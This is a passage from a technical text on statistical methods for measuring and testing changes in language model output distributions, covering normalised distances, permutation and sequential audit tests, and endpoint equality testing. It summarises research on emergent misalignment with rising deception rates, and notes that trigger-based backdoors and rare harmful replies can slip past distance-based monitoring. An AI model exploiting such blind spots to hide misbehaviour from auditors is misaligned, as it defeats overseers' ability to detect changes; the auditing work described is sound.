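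The median leaves out cases where a model gave identical predictions for both years. An appendix includes them. The ratio doesn't depend on direction. If a population becomes more religious and a model predicts an equally large move away from religion, the ratio is 1. *ChronoCulture* therefore measures direction separately, by comparing the changes in the cumulative shares.

### Base rates and headroom

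Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, adjust for starting points in another way. They study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models before and after training on each of thirteen datasets. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

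$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The denominator is the headroom, the largest increase still possible. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now always misbehaves, and a negative score means it misbehaves less often than before. W1 for a yes-or-no behaviour is the absolute difference between two rates, so the headroom score, apart from its sign, is also a reference ratio, the distance the model moved divided by its starting distance from a model that always misbehaves.

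The case for this adjustment is that a behaviour with a base rate of 70% can rise by only 30 percentage points, while one that starts at 0% can rise by 100. The case against is that it makes the same rise count for more when the behaviour was already common:

| Rate before | Rate after | Rise in percentage points | Headroom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 46% | 56% | 10 | 0.19 |
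| 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 60% | −10 | −0.33 |
| 70% | 0% | −70 | −2.33 |

Increases can't score above 1, but decreases have no common limit. One large improvement could therefore cancel out several severe deteriorations in an average.

The effect is visible for deception, where the base rates ranged from 46% to 70%. Gemma-4-31B had a deception score of 0.425, although its average over all behaviours was only 0.079. Depending on where its base rate lay in that range, the score corresponds to a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points, which is still substantial but much less than 0.425 might suggest. Deception accounts for about 70% of the sum of the model's eight scores. Domingues and colleagues warn that the deception scores should be read with the limited headroom in mind, and they publish the base rates and raw differences.

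Each model has its own base rate and therefore its own unit. Suppose one model goes from 46% to 66% and another goes from 70% to 85%. The first has the larger rise, 20 points against 15, but the lower headroom score, 0.37 against 0.50. Headroom scores can therefore rank the models in a single column differently from raw changes. The same is true of progress scores when the models in a table start at different distances from the target.

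Domingues and colleagues use the average over behaviours only to rank models, and treat the eight separate scores as the main result. They have good evidence for this choice from scoring all 104 trained models with a common test that reduces misalignment to one rate over eight questions. Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28. The corresponding difference was 0.07 when they tested one trained model on different random selections of items. They report this 0.07 measurement floor next to the results instead of dividing by it, so readers can see both the size of a difference and how it compares with noise.

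### Another model's distance and the averaging trap

The remaining option is to divide the distances in each column by one model's distance, so that the reference model's row contains only 1s. Sato and colleagues calculate relative errors this way in their test of the word mover's distance, with normalised word counts as the reference method. The ratios are easy to read within a single column. If the reference model is 0.5 steps from the human answers and another model is 0.6 steps away, the ratio is 1.2, so the other model is 20% further away. The ratio would also be 1.2 if the distances were 2.5 and 3, so it doesn't show whether either model is close to the human answers.

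Dividing by a reference distance causes the most trouble when the ratios are averaged over columns. Suppose model A is at distances 2 and 10 from two targets, and model B is at distances 4 and 5. B's ratios are 2 and 0.5 when A is the reference, and A's ratios are 0.5 and 2 when B is the reference. Both pairs average 1.25, so whichever model is the reference appears closer to the targets.

| Summary (lower is closer) | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
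|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after dividing by A's distances | 1 | 1.25 | A |
| Mean after dividing by B's distances | 1.25 | 1 | B |
| Geometric mean after dividing by A's distances | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Geometric mean after dividing by B's distances | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Whichever model serves as the reference comes out ahead. The distances haven't changed, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the reference.

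The cause is that a mean of ratios is a weighted sum of the original distances. With k columns, distances $d_j$ and units $u_j$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{d_j}{u_j}$$

so a column counts for more when the reference is close to the target. Dividing by A's distances gives the columns weights of 1/2 and 1/10, which makes one unit in the left column worth five in the right one. This favours A, which does well on the left. Dividing by B's distances gives weights of 1/4 and 1/5, so one unit on the left is worth only 1.25 on the right.

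Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, described this problem for computer benchmarks, where engineers divide each program's running time by its time on a reference machine. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies k ratios and takes the k-th root. The textbook chapter *Choosing the Right Mean* gives a more extreme example, in which two computers' running-time ratios are 10 and 0.1 whichever one is the reference. The ordinary mean of these ratios is 5.05, so the reference computer always appears 5.05 times as fast as the other.

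The geometric mean gives consistent results because the units cancel. For two columns,

$$\frac{\sqrt{(a_1/u_1)(a_2/u_2)}}{\sqrt{(b_1/u_1)(b_2/u_2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1 a_2}{b_1 b_2}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are A's distances and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are B's. The units $u_1$ and $u_2$ have disappeared, so any reference gives the same comparison. With A and B it is $\sqrt{20/20} = 1$.

The geometric mean is consistent, but it treats equal proportional changes as equally important, so halving a distance from 0.02 to 0.01 makes up for doubling another from 5 to 10. If both columns in the example are in the same unit, A's distances add up to 12 and B's to 9, and an analyst who cares about the total would not call that a tie. A distance of 0 in any column makes the geometric mean 0, however large the other distances are. The method also can't be used for progress and headroom scores, because they can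 be negative.

The ordinary mean isn't always wrong. If the analyst chose the units for a reason that doesn't depend on which models are in the table, such as the width of each survey scale, that reason also justifies the weights. The problem is most serious when the units come from one of the models being compared. A noise floor can cause a milder version. DataEval summarises drift with the ordinary mean of the feature ratios, so features that happen to have a small baseline distance count for more.

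### Noise in both distances

#### Ratios pulled towards 1

Sampling error adds to nearly every measured distance, so the ratio of two distances makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose a model is at a true distance of 0.1 from the target and the reference model is at 0.4, giving a true ratio of 0.25. If sampling error adds 1 to both distances, the measured ratio is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79.

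Real sampling error does not simply add to the true distance. For a pure shift measured by W2, the squares of the two add, which gives a ratio of 0.93. The model has covered 75% of the distance to the target, but its measured progress is 21% under simple addition and 7% if the squares add. A method that works well can therefore look almost useless in a high-dimensional comparison.

The ratio's bias towards 1 shrinks as samples grow, so papers that use different sample sizes can report different ratios for the same models. If the floor simply adds to each distance, subtracting it before dividing removes this bias, but the result is then very sensitive to errors in the estimated floor. In the example, subtracting the exact floor of 1 gives (1.1 − 1)/(1.4 − 1) = 0.25. An estimate of 0.8 gives 0.50, and an estimate of 1.2 gives −0.50.

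#### Uncertain denominators

A reference distance estimated from data has its own error, and underestimating it raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, a distance of 0.10 divided by a reference distance of 0.05 gives a ratio of 2. If the reference distance could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, the ratio could range from 1.4 to 3.3. Errors in the reference distance therefore raise the ratio on average.

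A noise floor is especially prone to this problem when it comes from a single pair of samples. If each response either shows a behaviour or doesn't, two samples from the same model will sometimes have nearly the same rate by chance. The denominator is then close to zero, and the ratio can be very large. With three large samples of equal size from the same source, one each for training, validation and new data, the ratio exceeds DataEval's default threshold of 1.4 in about 38% of cases. With ten independent behaviours of this kind, at least one ratio exceeds the threshold 99% of the time, even though the source hasn't changed.

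Averaging the noise floor over many random splits of the reference data gives a much steadier denominator. The share of false alarms for one such feature then falls from 38% to 26%. The remaining false alarms come from the randomness of the new sample, so a fixed cut-off such as 1.4 is still not a significance test, even with a steady denominator. Repeated splits also provide an interval for the noise floor.

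To calculate an interval for a ratio, the analyst should recompute both distances in every resample. Wu and Lim do this with 5,000 resamples of the test requests, keeping the original model, the unlearned model and the oracle matched on each request. The interval then accounts for errors in the numerator and the denominator, and for their tendency to move together. It covers only uncertainty from the choice of requests, not from training. For Qwen3-4B, repeating the training with a different random seed changed progress from 0.28 to −0.18.

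The rows in a column usually share a denominator, so an error in the denominator makes every ratio in the column too high or too low by the same factor. This doesn't change their ranking, but it does change the column's weight in an average over columns.

### Symmetric tables that lose their symmetry

A table of distances between every pair of models is symmetric, but dividing each column by its own unit destroys this. Suppose A and B are 2 apart, A and C are 3 apart, and B and C are 4 apart. The noise floors are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. Dividing each column by its model's noise floor gives:

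| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | – |

The pair A and B now has two values, 4 and 2. A's nearest neighbour is B in column A, as in the original distances, but C in row A, because C has the largest noise floor and therefore the smallest ratios. Programs that group models or draw a map of them need one distance per pair, so some may reject such a table and others may use only half of it.

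Dividing each distance by the average of the two models' noise floors restores symmetry, but the triangle inequality can still fail, as it can with pooled scales. Dividing every distance in the table by the same number preserves both properties, and the noise floors can go in a separate row.

### Comparisons within and across columns

Dividing every distance in a column by the same unit preserves the models' ranking and the ratios between their distances, so a model twice as far from the target as another stays twice as far. Both can change if each row has its own denominator, as with headroom scores, or with progress scores for models that started in different places. Those scores measure what fraction of its own gap each model has closed.

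Each column has its own reference distance, so comparing ratios across columns also compares those reference distances. Suppose a model has a ratio of 3 for politeness and 2 for length. If the reference distances are noise floors, politeness has changed more relative to sampling error, perhaps only because politeness scores are less noisy. If they are starting distances, the model is now three times as far from the politeness target as it was at the start, and twice as far from the length target. Neither result implies that politeness has changed more in a way that would matter to a user.

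Some comparisons across columns do not depend on the units. Model A is half as far from the left-hand target as B and twice as far from the right-hand one, whatever the reference distance. Counts of how many columns each model is closer in also stay the same, although they ignore the size of the differences. If one model is closer in every column, it has the lower average whatever the column units. A and B are each closer in one column, so their ranking by average depends on how much weight each column gets.

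A paper that publishes ratios should also give the undivided distances with their units, the denominators, and the noise floor at the same sample size. For example, "progress of 0.60" could mean a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 or from 0.05 to 0.02. If the noise floor is 0.04, the first fall is probably real, but the second could easily be due to chance. Readers also need to know which columns had a denominator too small to use, and whether the researchers dropped those columns or substituted a minimum value.

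Anyone who averages ratios should state whether they averaged before or after dividing, and repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable reference. If the ranking changes, as it does for A and B, they should report the separate columns as the result and not use the average to decide which model is closer.

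## Testing whether a model has changed

After an update, an analyst may want to know whether the model's output distribution has changed, by how much, and whether the change is too large. One comparison may answer only some of these questions. Suppose the share of "yes" answers to a question rises after an update. The analyst codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and will tolerate a W1 of up to 0.05.

| Change in "yes" answers | Answers per version | W1 | p-value | 95% interval for W1 |
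|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 100,000 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| 50% to 75% | 20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 to 0.54 |

The p-value is the probability of measuring a distance at least this large if the two versions were identical. The rise to 51% is almost certainly real, but it is well within the tolerance. The rise to 75% looks 25 times as large, but with so few answers it could be due to chance. Its interval runs from below the tolerance to far above it, so the data don't show whether the change is acceptable.

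### The permutation test

A permutation test calculates a p-value by shuffling the labels that say which version produced each response. It works with W1 or any other distance:

1. Compute the distance between the two real samples.
2. Pool all the responses and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these groups in the same way.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.
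5. Divide the count plus 1 by B plus 1.

If the versions are identical, any response could equally well have come from either, so the real split is one of many equally likely splits. Adding 1 counts the real split among them, so the p-value is never 0. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

In the earlier example of two batches of 100 answers from one model, with 53 and 46 yeses, W1 was 0.07. About 40% of shuffles give a distance at least that large, so the p-value is about 0.40.

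The test is still valid despite the noise floor, because sampling error raises the shuffled distances as well. Computing the column scales from the pooled samples doesn't affect its validity either, because the pool is the same in every shuffle. The noise floor does reduce the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply this test to similarities between embedded responses. They shuffle the responses and recompute the similarities each time. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be a mistake, because similarities that share a response are correlated.

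Rauba and colleagues' results show why the size of a change and its p-value should be reported in separate columns. Telling a model to act as a nurse before a healthcare question produced the same measured change, 0.24, in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but the change was significant at the 5% level only for Gemma. They also stress that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in the chosen similarity measure.

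#### Shuffling within prompts

When both versions answer the same prompts, the shuffle should keep each response with its prompt. Suppose the old version refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test and answers all 50 benign ones. The new version differs only in answering 6 of the harmful requests. The refusal rate falls from 50% to 44%, so the pooled W1 is 0.06.

If the analyst shuffles all 200 responses freely, about 48% of shuffles give a distance of at least 0.06. Many of these shuffles put more responses to harmful requests in one group than in the other, which can't happen in the real comparison. The analyst can instead toss a coin for each prompt and swap its two responses on heads. Then only the 6 prompts with different responses affect the distance, and it reaches 0.06 only if all 6 differences are in the same direction. This happens in 2 of 64 cases, so the p-value is 0.03 instead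 of 0.48.

*Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) proves that shuffling within bins gives a valid p-value when the samples in each bin are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Here each prompt is a bin. If each version gives ten responses per prompt, the analyst randomly splits each prompt's 20 responses into two groups of ten.

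If the versions answered different prompts, the analyst should keep all the responses to each prompt together when shuffling, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

### Bootstrap intervals near zero

The bootstrap is the usual way to calculate an interval for a distance. The analyst draws a new sample from each original sample, with replacement and of the same size, and computes the distance between the new samples. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the distances form the interval.

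A bootstrap confidence interval for the distance works poorly when the true distance is near zero. The distance can't be negative, and with continuous scores two resamples almost never match exactly, so the interval lies above zero even when the models are identical. An analyst who checks whether it includes zero will almost always conclude that the model has changed.

Resampling also adds a second round of sampling error to the first. When two samples of 1,000 values come from the same bell curve, the true distance is 0, but the measured W1 averages about 0.06 standard deviations and the bootstrap distances average about 0.08.

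*Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces* (Sommerfeld and Munk, 2016) shows that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as survey answers, however large the samples are. For yes-or-no answers, the graph of W1 against the difference between the two rates of "yes" has a sharp corner at zero. The bootstrap relies on small errors in the data changing the distance proportionally, which they don't do at a corner.

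The same problem can arise when the models differ. On a numbered scale, W1 adds up the absolute gaps between cumulative shares, so it has a corner wherever two cumulative shares are equal. In the first section's example, P and R both give the answer 1 half the time, so W1 has a corner there even though the distance between them is 0.5.

Sommerfeld and Munk's remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original samples, but the analyst has to choose how small. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) proposes a hybrid for sliced distances. It starts with a wider interval that needs few assumptions, and switches to the bootstrap only if that interval excludes zero and neither sample contains repeated points. For most comparisons, a permutation test can show whether there is any change, and a bootstrap interval is worth reporting once the distance is well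 above the noise floor.

### Testing many columns

An analyst who tests 67 feature columns at the 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the columns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 67 columns, the threshold is 0.00075, and a permutation test needs at least 1,339 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The correction also reduces power, so keeping 80% power for a given effect takes about 2.3 times as many responses as a single test, according to the formula in Rauba and colleagues.

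Their persona results show how much the correction can matter. They tested eight personas on each of nine models, and 18 of the 72 tests had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce 3.6 on average, so some personas probably do change the responses. But the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0007, and only two p-values were below 0.001, so at most two individual results would remain significant.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the level divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the level divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer columns. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the columns it flags. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni flags one column, Holm three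 and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Unlike these methods, a permutation test can use correlations between columns if it shuffles whole responses and records the largest scaled column distance in each shuffle. A column counts as changed if its scaled distance in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of these maximums. When several columns measure nearly the same thing, this threshold is lower than Bonferroni's.

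### The behavioural shift audit

An analyst who monitors a model continuously needs a test that can be checked as the data arrive. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch makes a false positive more likely. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a sequential test based on betting, which also lets the user set how much change to tolerate.

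The audit sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a classifier gives each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, tries to assign higher values to the original model's scores than to the current model's. The test starts with a "wealth" of 1. For each pair of toxicity scores b and b′, it multiplies the wealth by

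$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is the tolerance. If the models are within the tolerance, this factor is at most 1 on average, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The test reports a change when it does, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% whenever the analyst stops. If every pair multiplied the wealth by 1.05, the test would report a change after 62 pairs.

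#### The neural-network distance

The tolerance limits a "neural net distance", the largest difference in mean output φ that the permitted networks can produce between the two sets of toxicity scores. This resembles the dual form of W1, but W1 limits the slope of the scoring function, while the neural net distance limits the function's output to a range narrower than −0.5 to 0.5. As a result, the distance can't exceed the total variation between the score distributions, and it isn't in units of toxicity, so a value of 0.076 doesn't mean that scores moved by 0.076 on average.

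Richter and colleagues also reported W1 for seven variants of Llama3-8B. Mean toxicity, W1 and the neural-network distance rose together across the variants. The researchers chose not to base the test on W1 because an estimated distance doesn't come with a rule for deciding whether the model has changed. A permutation test provides such a rule, but only for a sample size fixed in advance.

#### Detection and false alarms

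Richter and colleagues created models with known changes by fine-tuning Llama3, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe responses and saving ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Checkpoints further from the original took fewer samples to detect.

The false-positive rate stayed below 5% when each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, was also run after every batch. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs (2 of 24) for two of the three models. These counts are so small that the theory is a better reason than this experiment to avoid repeated testing.

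#### Choosing the tolerance

Richter and colleagues based their tolerances on changes that an auditor might consider acceptable or unacceptable. The neural-network distance between Llama3 and the same model with different sampling settings was 0.0038. The distance from Llama3 to a version fine-tuned to refuse less was 0.076, twenty times as large.

They then tested five versions of Llama3 fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code. At the lowest tolerances, the test flagged all five in every run. It flagged each version less often as the tolerance rose towards that version's estimated distance from the original. The most toxic version was one fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, rather than the less refusing model.

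The test's result depends heavily on the change used to set the tolerance. For translation quality, Richter and colleagues used the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama3, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a multilingual one in nearly all runs after 100 samples. The examples had a much larger effect on the 70-billion-parameter version, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. With up to 600 samples, the test then detected no difference above the tolerance between that version and a larger multilingual model.

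Tolerances also depend on how much data the analyst uses to estimate them. For the more heavily altered checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising until the researchers had used the whole dataset. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only with the same network and a similar amount of data. To show that a model is within the tolerance, the analyst needs an interval for the distance whose upper end is below the tolerance, because a test that doesn't reject isn't proof of this.

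Richter and colleagues state that the test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, collecting more responses to the same prompts won't reveal the backdoor.

### A split-half human baseline

When the reference is a group of people, the distance between two random halves of the group is a natural tolerance. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used this baseline to judge how well language models simulate survey respondents. Nieth and colleagues' human baseline for writing style uses the same idea.

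Cummins used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Nine language models simulated the same people under 252 configurations, which varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately.

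Cummins divided every score by the width of its scale before computing W1. The human baseline comes from 2,000 random splits of the 85 people. The ranges cover the middle 95% of splits or configurations.

| Scale | Between human halves | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |

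The just-world scale is 30 points wide, so the average configuration was 5.7 points from the human answers, compared with 1.5 points between two halves of the human sample. But on each scale, some configurations were within the human range. A researcher who tried many configurations and reported only the best could claim that language models match people, while one who happened to choose a poor configuration could claim that they don't.

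A configuration that did well on one scale didn't reliably do well on the other. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.25. Tuning on one questionnaire therefore gives little help in choosing a configuration for the next.

The human ranges show how much the distance varies between random halves of this group. They are not confidence intervals for the distance between people and models. The baseline is also slightly too high, because each half has only 42 or 43 people, while most model comparisons had about 85 on each side. With 85 people in each half, the just-world baseline would be about 0.035 instead of 0.05.

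### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and a customer may want to check that an endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) serves that model unchanged. A provider can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision). It can also watermark or fine-tune the model without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, and uses MMD rather than the earth mover's distance.

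Their kernel gives two responses a similarity of 0 if they answer different prompts. For the same prompt, it counts the positions where the responses have the same token or character. They get p-values by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the reference model. If extra reference samples are too expensive, they can shuffle the existing samples instead.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Power varied greatly between cases. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test always detected 4-bit weights but detected 8-bit weights in only 8% of trials, close to the 5% false-alarm rate.

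#### The audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so an endpoint failed only if it differed significantly from both. They tested at the 1% level with up to three sets of prompts (Wikipedia passages, coding problems and general instructions) and applied a Bonferroni correction across the sets. They repeated each test on ten samples and required a rejection in at least half.

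Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, some with large differences. Perplexity's endpoint for Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the reference weights, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in coding accuracy, partly because two endpoints can give very different wrong answers.

An endpoint can pass without being identical to the reference. Together.ai's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and states that no provider knew of the research before its release.

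#### Why a test may prefer MMD

MMD is convenient for a permutation test because shuffling the labels doesn't change the similarities between responses. The program computes the similarities once and sums them differently for each shuffle. With exact W1, it can reuse the ground distances but has to solve a new transport problem each time. The usual estimate of squared MMD also averages zero when the models are identical, and its sampling error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension.

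The choice of kernel matters as much as the choice of MMD. A kernel that counts only exact matches can in principle detect any difference, but long responses almost never match exactly, so it had little power in small samples. The position-by-position kernel was more powerful, even though it can't detect every difference. For example, suppose one model answers "yes, sir" and "no, madam" equally often, and another answers "yes, madam" and "no, sir" equally often. Each word is as common at each position in one model as in the other, so the MMD with this kernel is 0.

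Gao and colleagues did not compare their test with one based on W1, so their results don't show that MMD is always more powerful. For a single score such as toxicity, W1 takes little compute and its units are easier to interpret than MMD's.

#### Allowing for legitimate settings

An honest provider can also fail the test if its sampling settings differ from the auditor's. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, therefore replaces the single reference with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that differ in settings such as temperature, repetition penalties and the default system prompt. In effect, these examples set the tolerance, instead of a distance.

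The wider definition of "unchanged" makes detection much harder. Suppose a provider secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests and thresholds high enough to cover every legitimate configuration, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' MMD test never detected the substitution. In a separate check with ten responses per prompt, it also failed to detect substitution at a rate of 25%.

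*API-TAIL*'s own test runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each response is under that model. It fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for most of the effect of legitimate settings, then counts the responses that are still extremely unlikely. For the main substitute models, it detected 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and the length of the responses. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Unlike a comparison of samples, this method requires the advertised model's weights, so a customer can't use it to audit a closed model.

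## Reading a distance as a summary of changed behaviour

A test can show that a model's outputs have changed without showing how. The distance also measures how large the change is, but a W1 of 0.05 between embedded responses could mean that every response has become slightly more formal or that one in thirty is now completely different. A small W1 rules out less than a reader might hope, and the dual form shows exactly what it rules out.

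### What a small distance guarantees

In the dual form, W1 is the largest gap in mean score that any function with a slope of at most 1 can show. Now take a score f with a slope of at most L, so that two responses a distance of 1 apart never differ by more than L in score. Dividing f by L gives a function with a slope of at most 1, whose means under P and Q can't differ by more than W1. Multiplying by L again gives

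$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big| \le L \cdot W_1(P,Q)$$

Suppose a company pays $20 per million output tokens, and W1 between the response lengths of two versions is 100 tokens. L is then $0.00002 per token, so the average cost of a response changes by at most $0.002. The bound holds for every score with that slope, including scores nobody has measured. It limits only averages, and individual responses can change by much more.

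Sampling error raises the computed W1 on average, which tends to make the bound more conservative. Replacing W1 with a substitute that takes less computation is riskier, because a sliced distance or a column average can be smaller than W1. The column average was 0 for the two medical models, even though one gives a dose without a warning in half its responses and the other never does.

Peyré proves that a version of the guarantee also holds for any random process applied to a model's output, such as a second model that summarises the first one's responses. If moving the second model's input by a distance of 1 never moves its output distribution by more than L, then W1 between the summaries is at most L times W1 between the original responses.

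### Yes-or-no judgements

Many safety questions, such as whether a response is harmful, have a yes-or-no answer. If harmful is coded as 1 and harmless as 0, the score differs by 1 between any harmful response and any harmless one, however close together they are. If the closest such pair is δ apart, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 1/δ.

As the earlier example about grants showed, embeddings can place a sentence very close to its negation. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a sentence and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94, which equals a straight-line distance of 0.35 between embeddings of unit length. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* attributes the problem to how encoders are trained, which is to learn what words mean from the words around them.

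A judgement that changes when someone negates that sentence has an L of at least 2.9. With a W1 of 0.05, the bound on the change in the rate of "yes" is then at least 14 percentage points. If another harmful response is only 0.02 from a harmless one, perhaps because one digit of a dose differs, L is at least 50. The bound is then at least 2.5, which rules nothing out because a rate cannot change by more than 1.

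A small W1 can also accompany a large change in the share of scores above a cut-off. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) compares a distribution with all its mass at 0.5 to one with half its mass at 0.5 and half at 0.5(1 + 1/n). W1 is 1/(4n), which goes to zero as n grows, but the share of values above 0.5 is 0% in the first distribution and 50% in the second for every n. If these were harm scores and a filter blocked everything above 0.5, a W1 of 0.0025 could accompany a change from blocking no responses to blocking half of them.

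A usable bound exists if one distribution has a density that never exceeds some value M, which means that its scores don't pile up at single values. The proof replaces the jump at the cut-off with a ramp of width w. The ramp has a slope of 1/w, so its mean changes by at most W1/w. Using the ramp instead of the jump costs at most another Mw/2, because the two differ only for scores on the ramp. The best choice of w gives, for any cut-off t,

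$$|F_P(t) - F_Q(t)| \le \sqrt{2M\, W_1(P,Q)}$$

When one distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the right-hand side is $0.89\sqrt{W_1}$, which matches the bound in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011). The square root makes this a weak guarantee, because a W1 of 0.01 standard deviations still allows a change of 9 percentage points. Guaranteeing a change below one point requires a W1 of about 0.000125, and the noise floor falls that low only with around 200 million responses per version.

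It is much easier to judge each response first and compare the labels, since W1 is then just the change in the rate.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose an update changes nothing except that a random fraction e of responses now comes from another distribution H, for example a set of harmful replies. The new distribution is Q = (1 − e)P + eH, so the difference Q − P equals e(H − P). The gap in mean score between Q and P is therefore e times the gap between H and P, whichever scoring function we use. The largest gap shrinks by the same factor:

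$$W_1(P,Q) = e \cdot W_1(P,H)$$

This is exact because W1 depends only on the difference between the two distributions and scales with it. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes W1 as a norm for this reason.

The table compares two cases. In one, 0.1% of responses are harmful, at a W1 of 1.5 from the model's usual output. In the other, a change of style shifts every response by 0.05 in the same direction.

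| Change | Responses affected | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.1% | 0.0015 |
| Slightly different style | 100% | 0.05 |

The change of style has 33 times as large an effect on W1 as the harmful responses. A service that sends a million responses a day would send 1,000 harmful ones, and it would have to send about 33,000 for W1 to reach the 0.05 that the change of style produces.

Most of the alternatives don't help. Total variation can't exceed 0.001 here, and MMD also shrinks in proportion to e. W2 does better because it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of e. If W2 between P and H is also 1.5, the rare replies can produce a W2 of up to 0.047, almost as much as the change of style.

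W1 can also be very sensitive to rare outputs if the representation places them far from the rest. *Kernel Trace Distance* (2025) shows that, when distances have no upper limit, moving a small share of outputs far enough can make W1 arbitrarily large. If one response in a thousand gets stuck in a loop and runs to 100,000 tokens, W1 on response length rises by about 100 tokens. It doesn't rise if one response in a thousand explains how to make a weapon but is of the usual length. A response's contribution to W1 depends on how far it moves in the chosen representation, so its severity matters only if the representation measures severity.

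### Direction and style

W1 has no sign, so two models can be equally far from a reference in opposite directions. This nearly happened in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. In that study, three models predicted the answers of 340 respondents to the 2022 US General Social Survey from six facts about each person, including age, education and party. One question used a five-point scale to ask whether vaccines are safe.

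| Model | Shift in the mean answer | W1 from the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 towards agreement | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 towards disagreement | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.05 | 0.38 |

GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everybody would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, eight times the real share. Their distances from the real answers are similar, but these distances alone don't show that the models erred in opposite directions. Their means are 1.23 points apart, so W1 between them is at least 1.23. By the triangle inequality, it is also at most 0.67 + 0.56 = 1.23, so the models are as far apart as their distances from the real answers allow.

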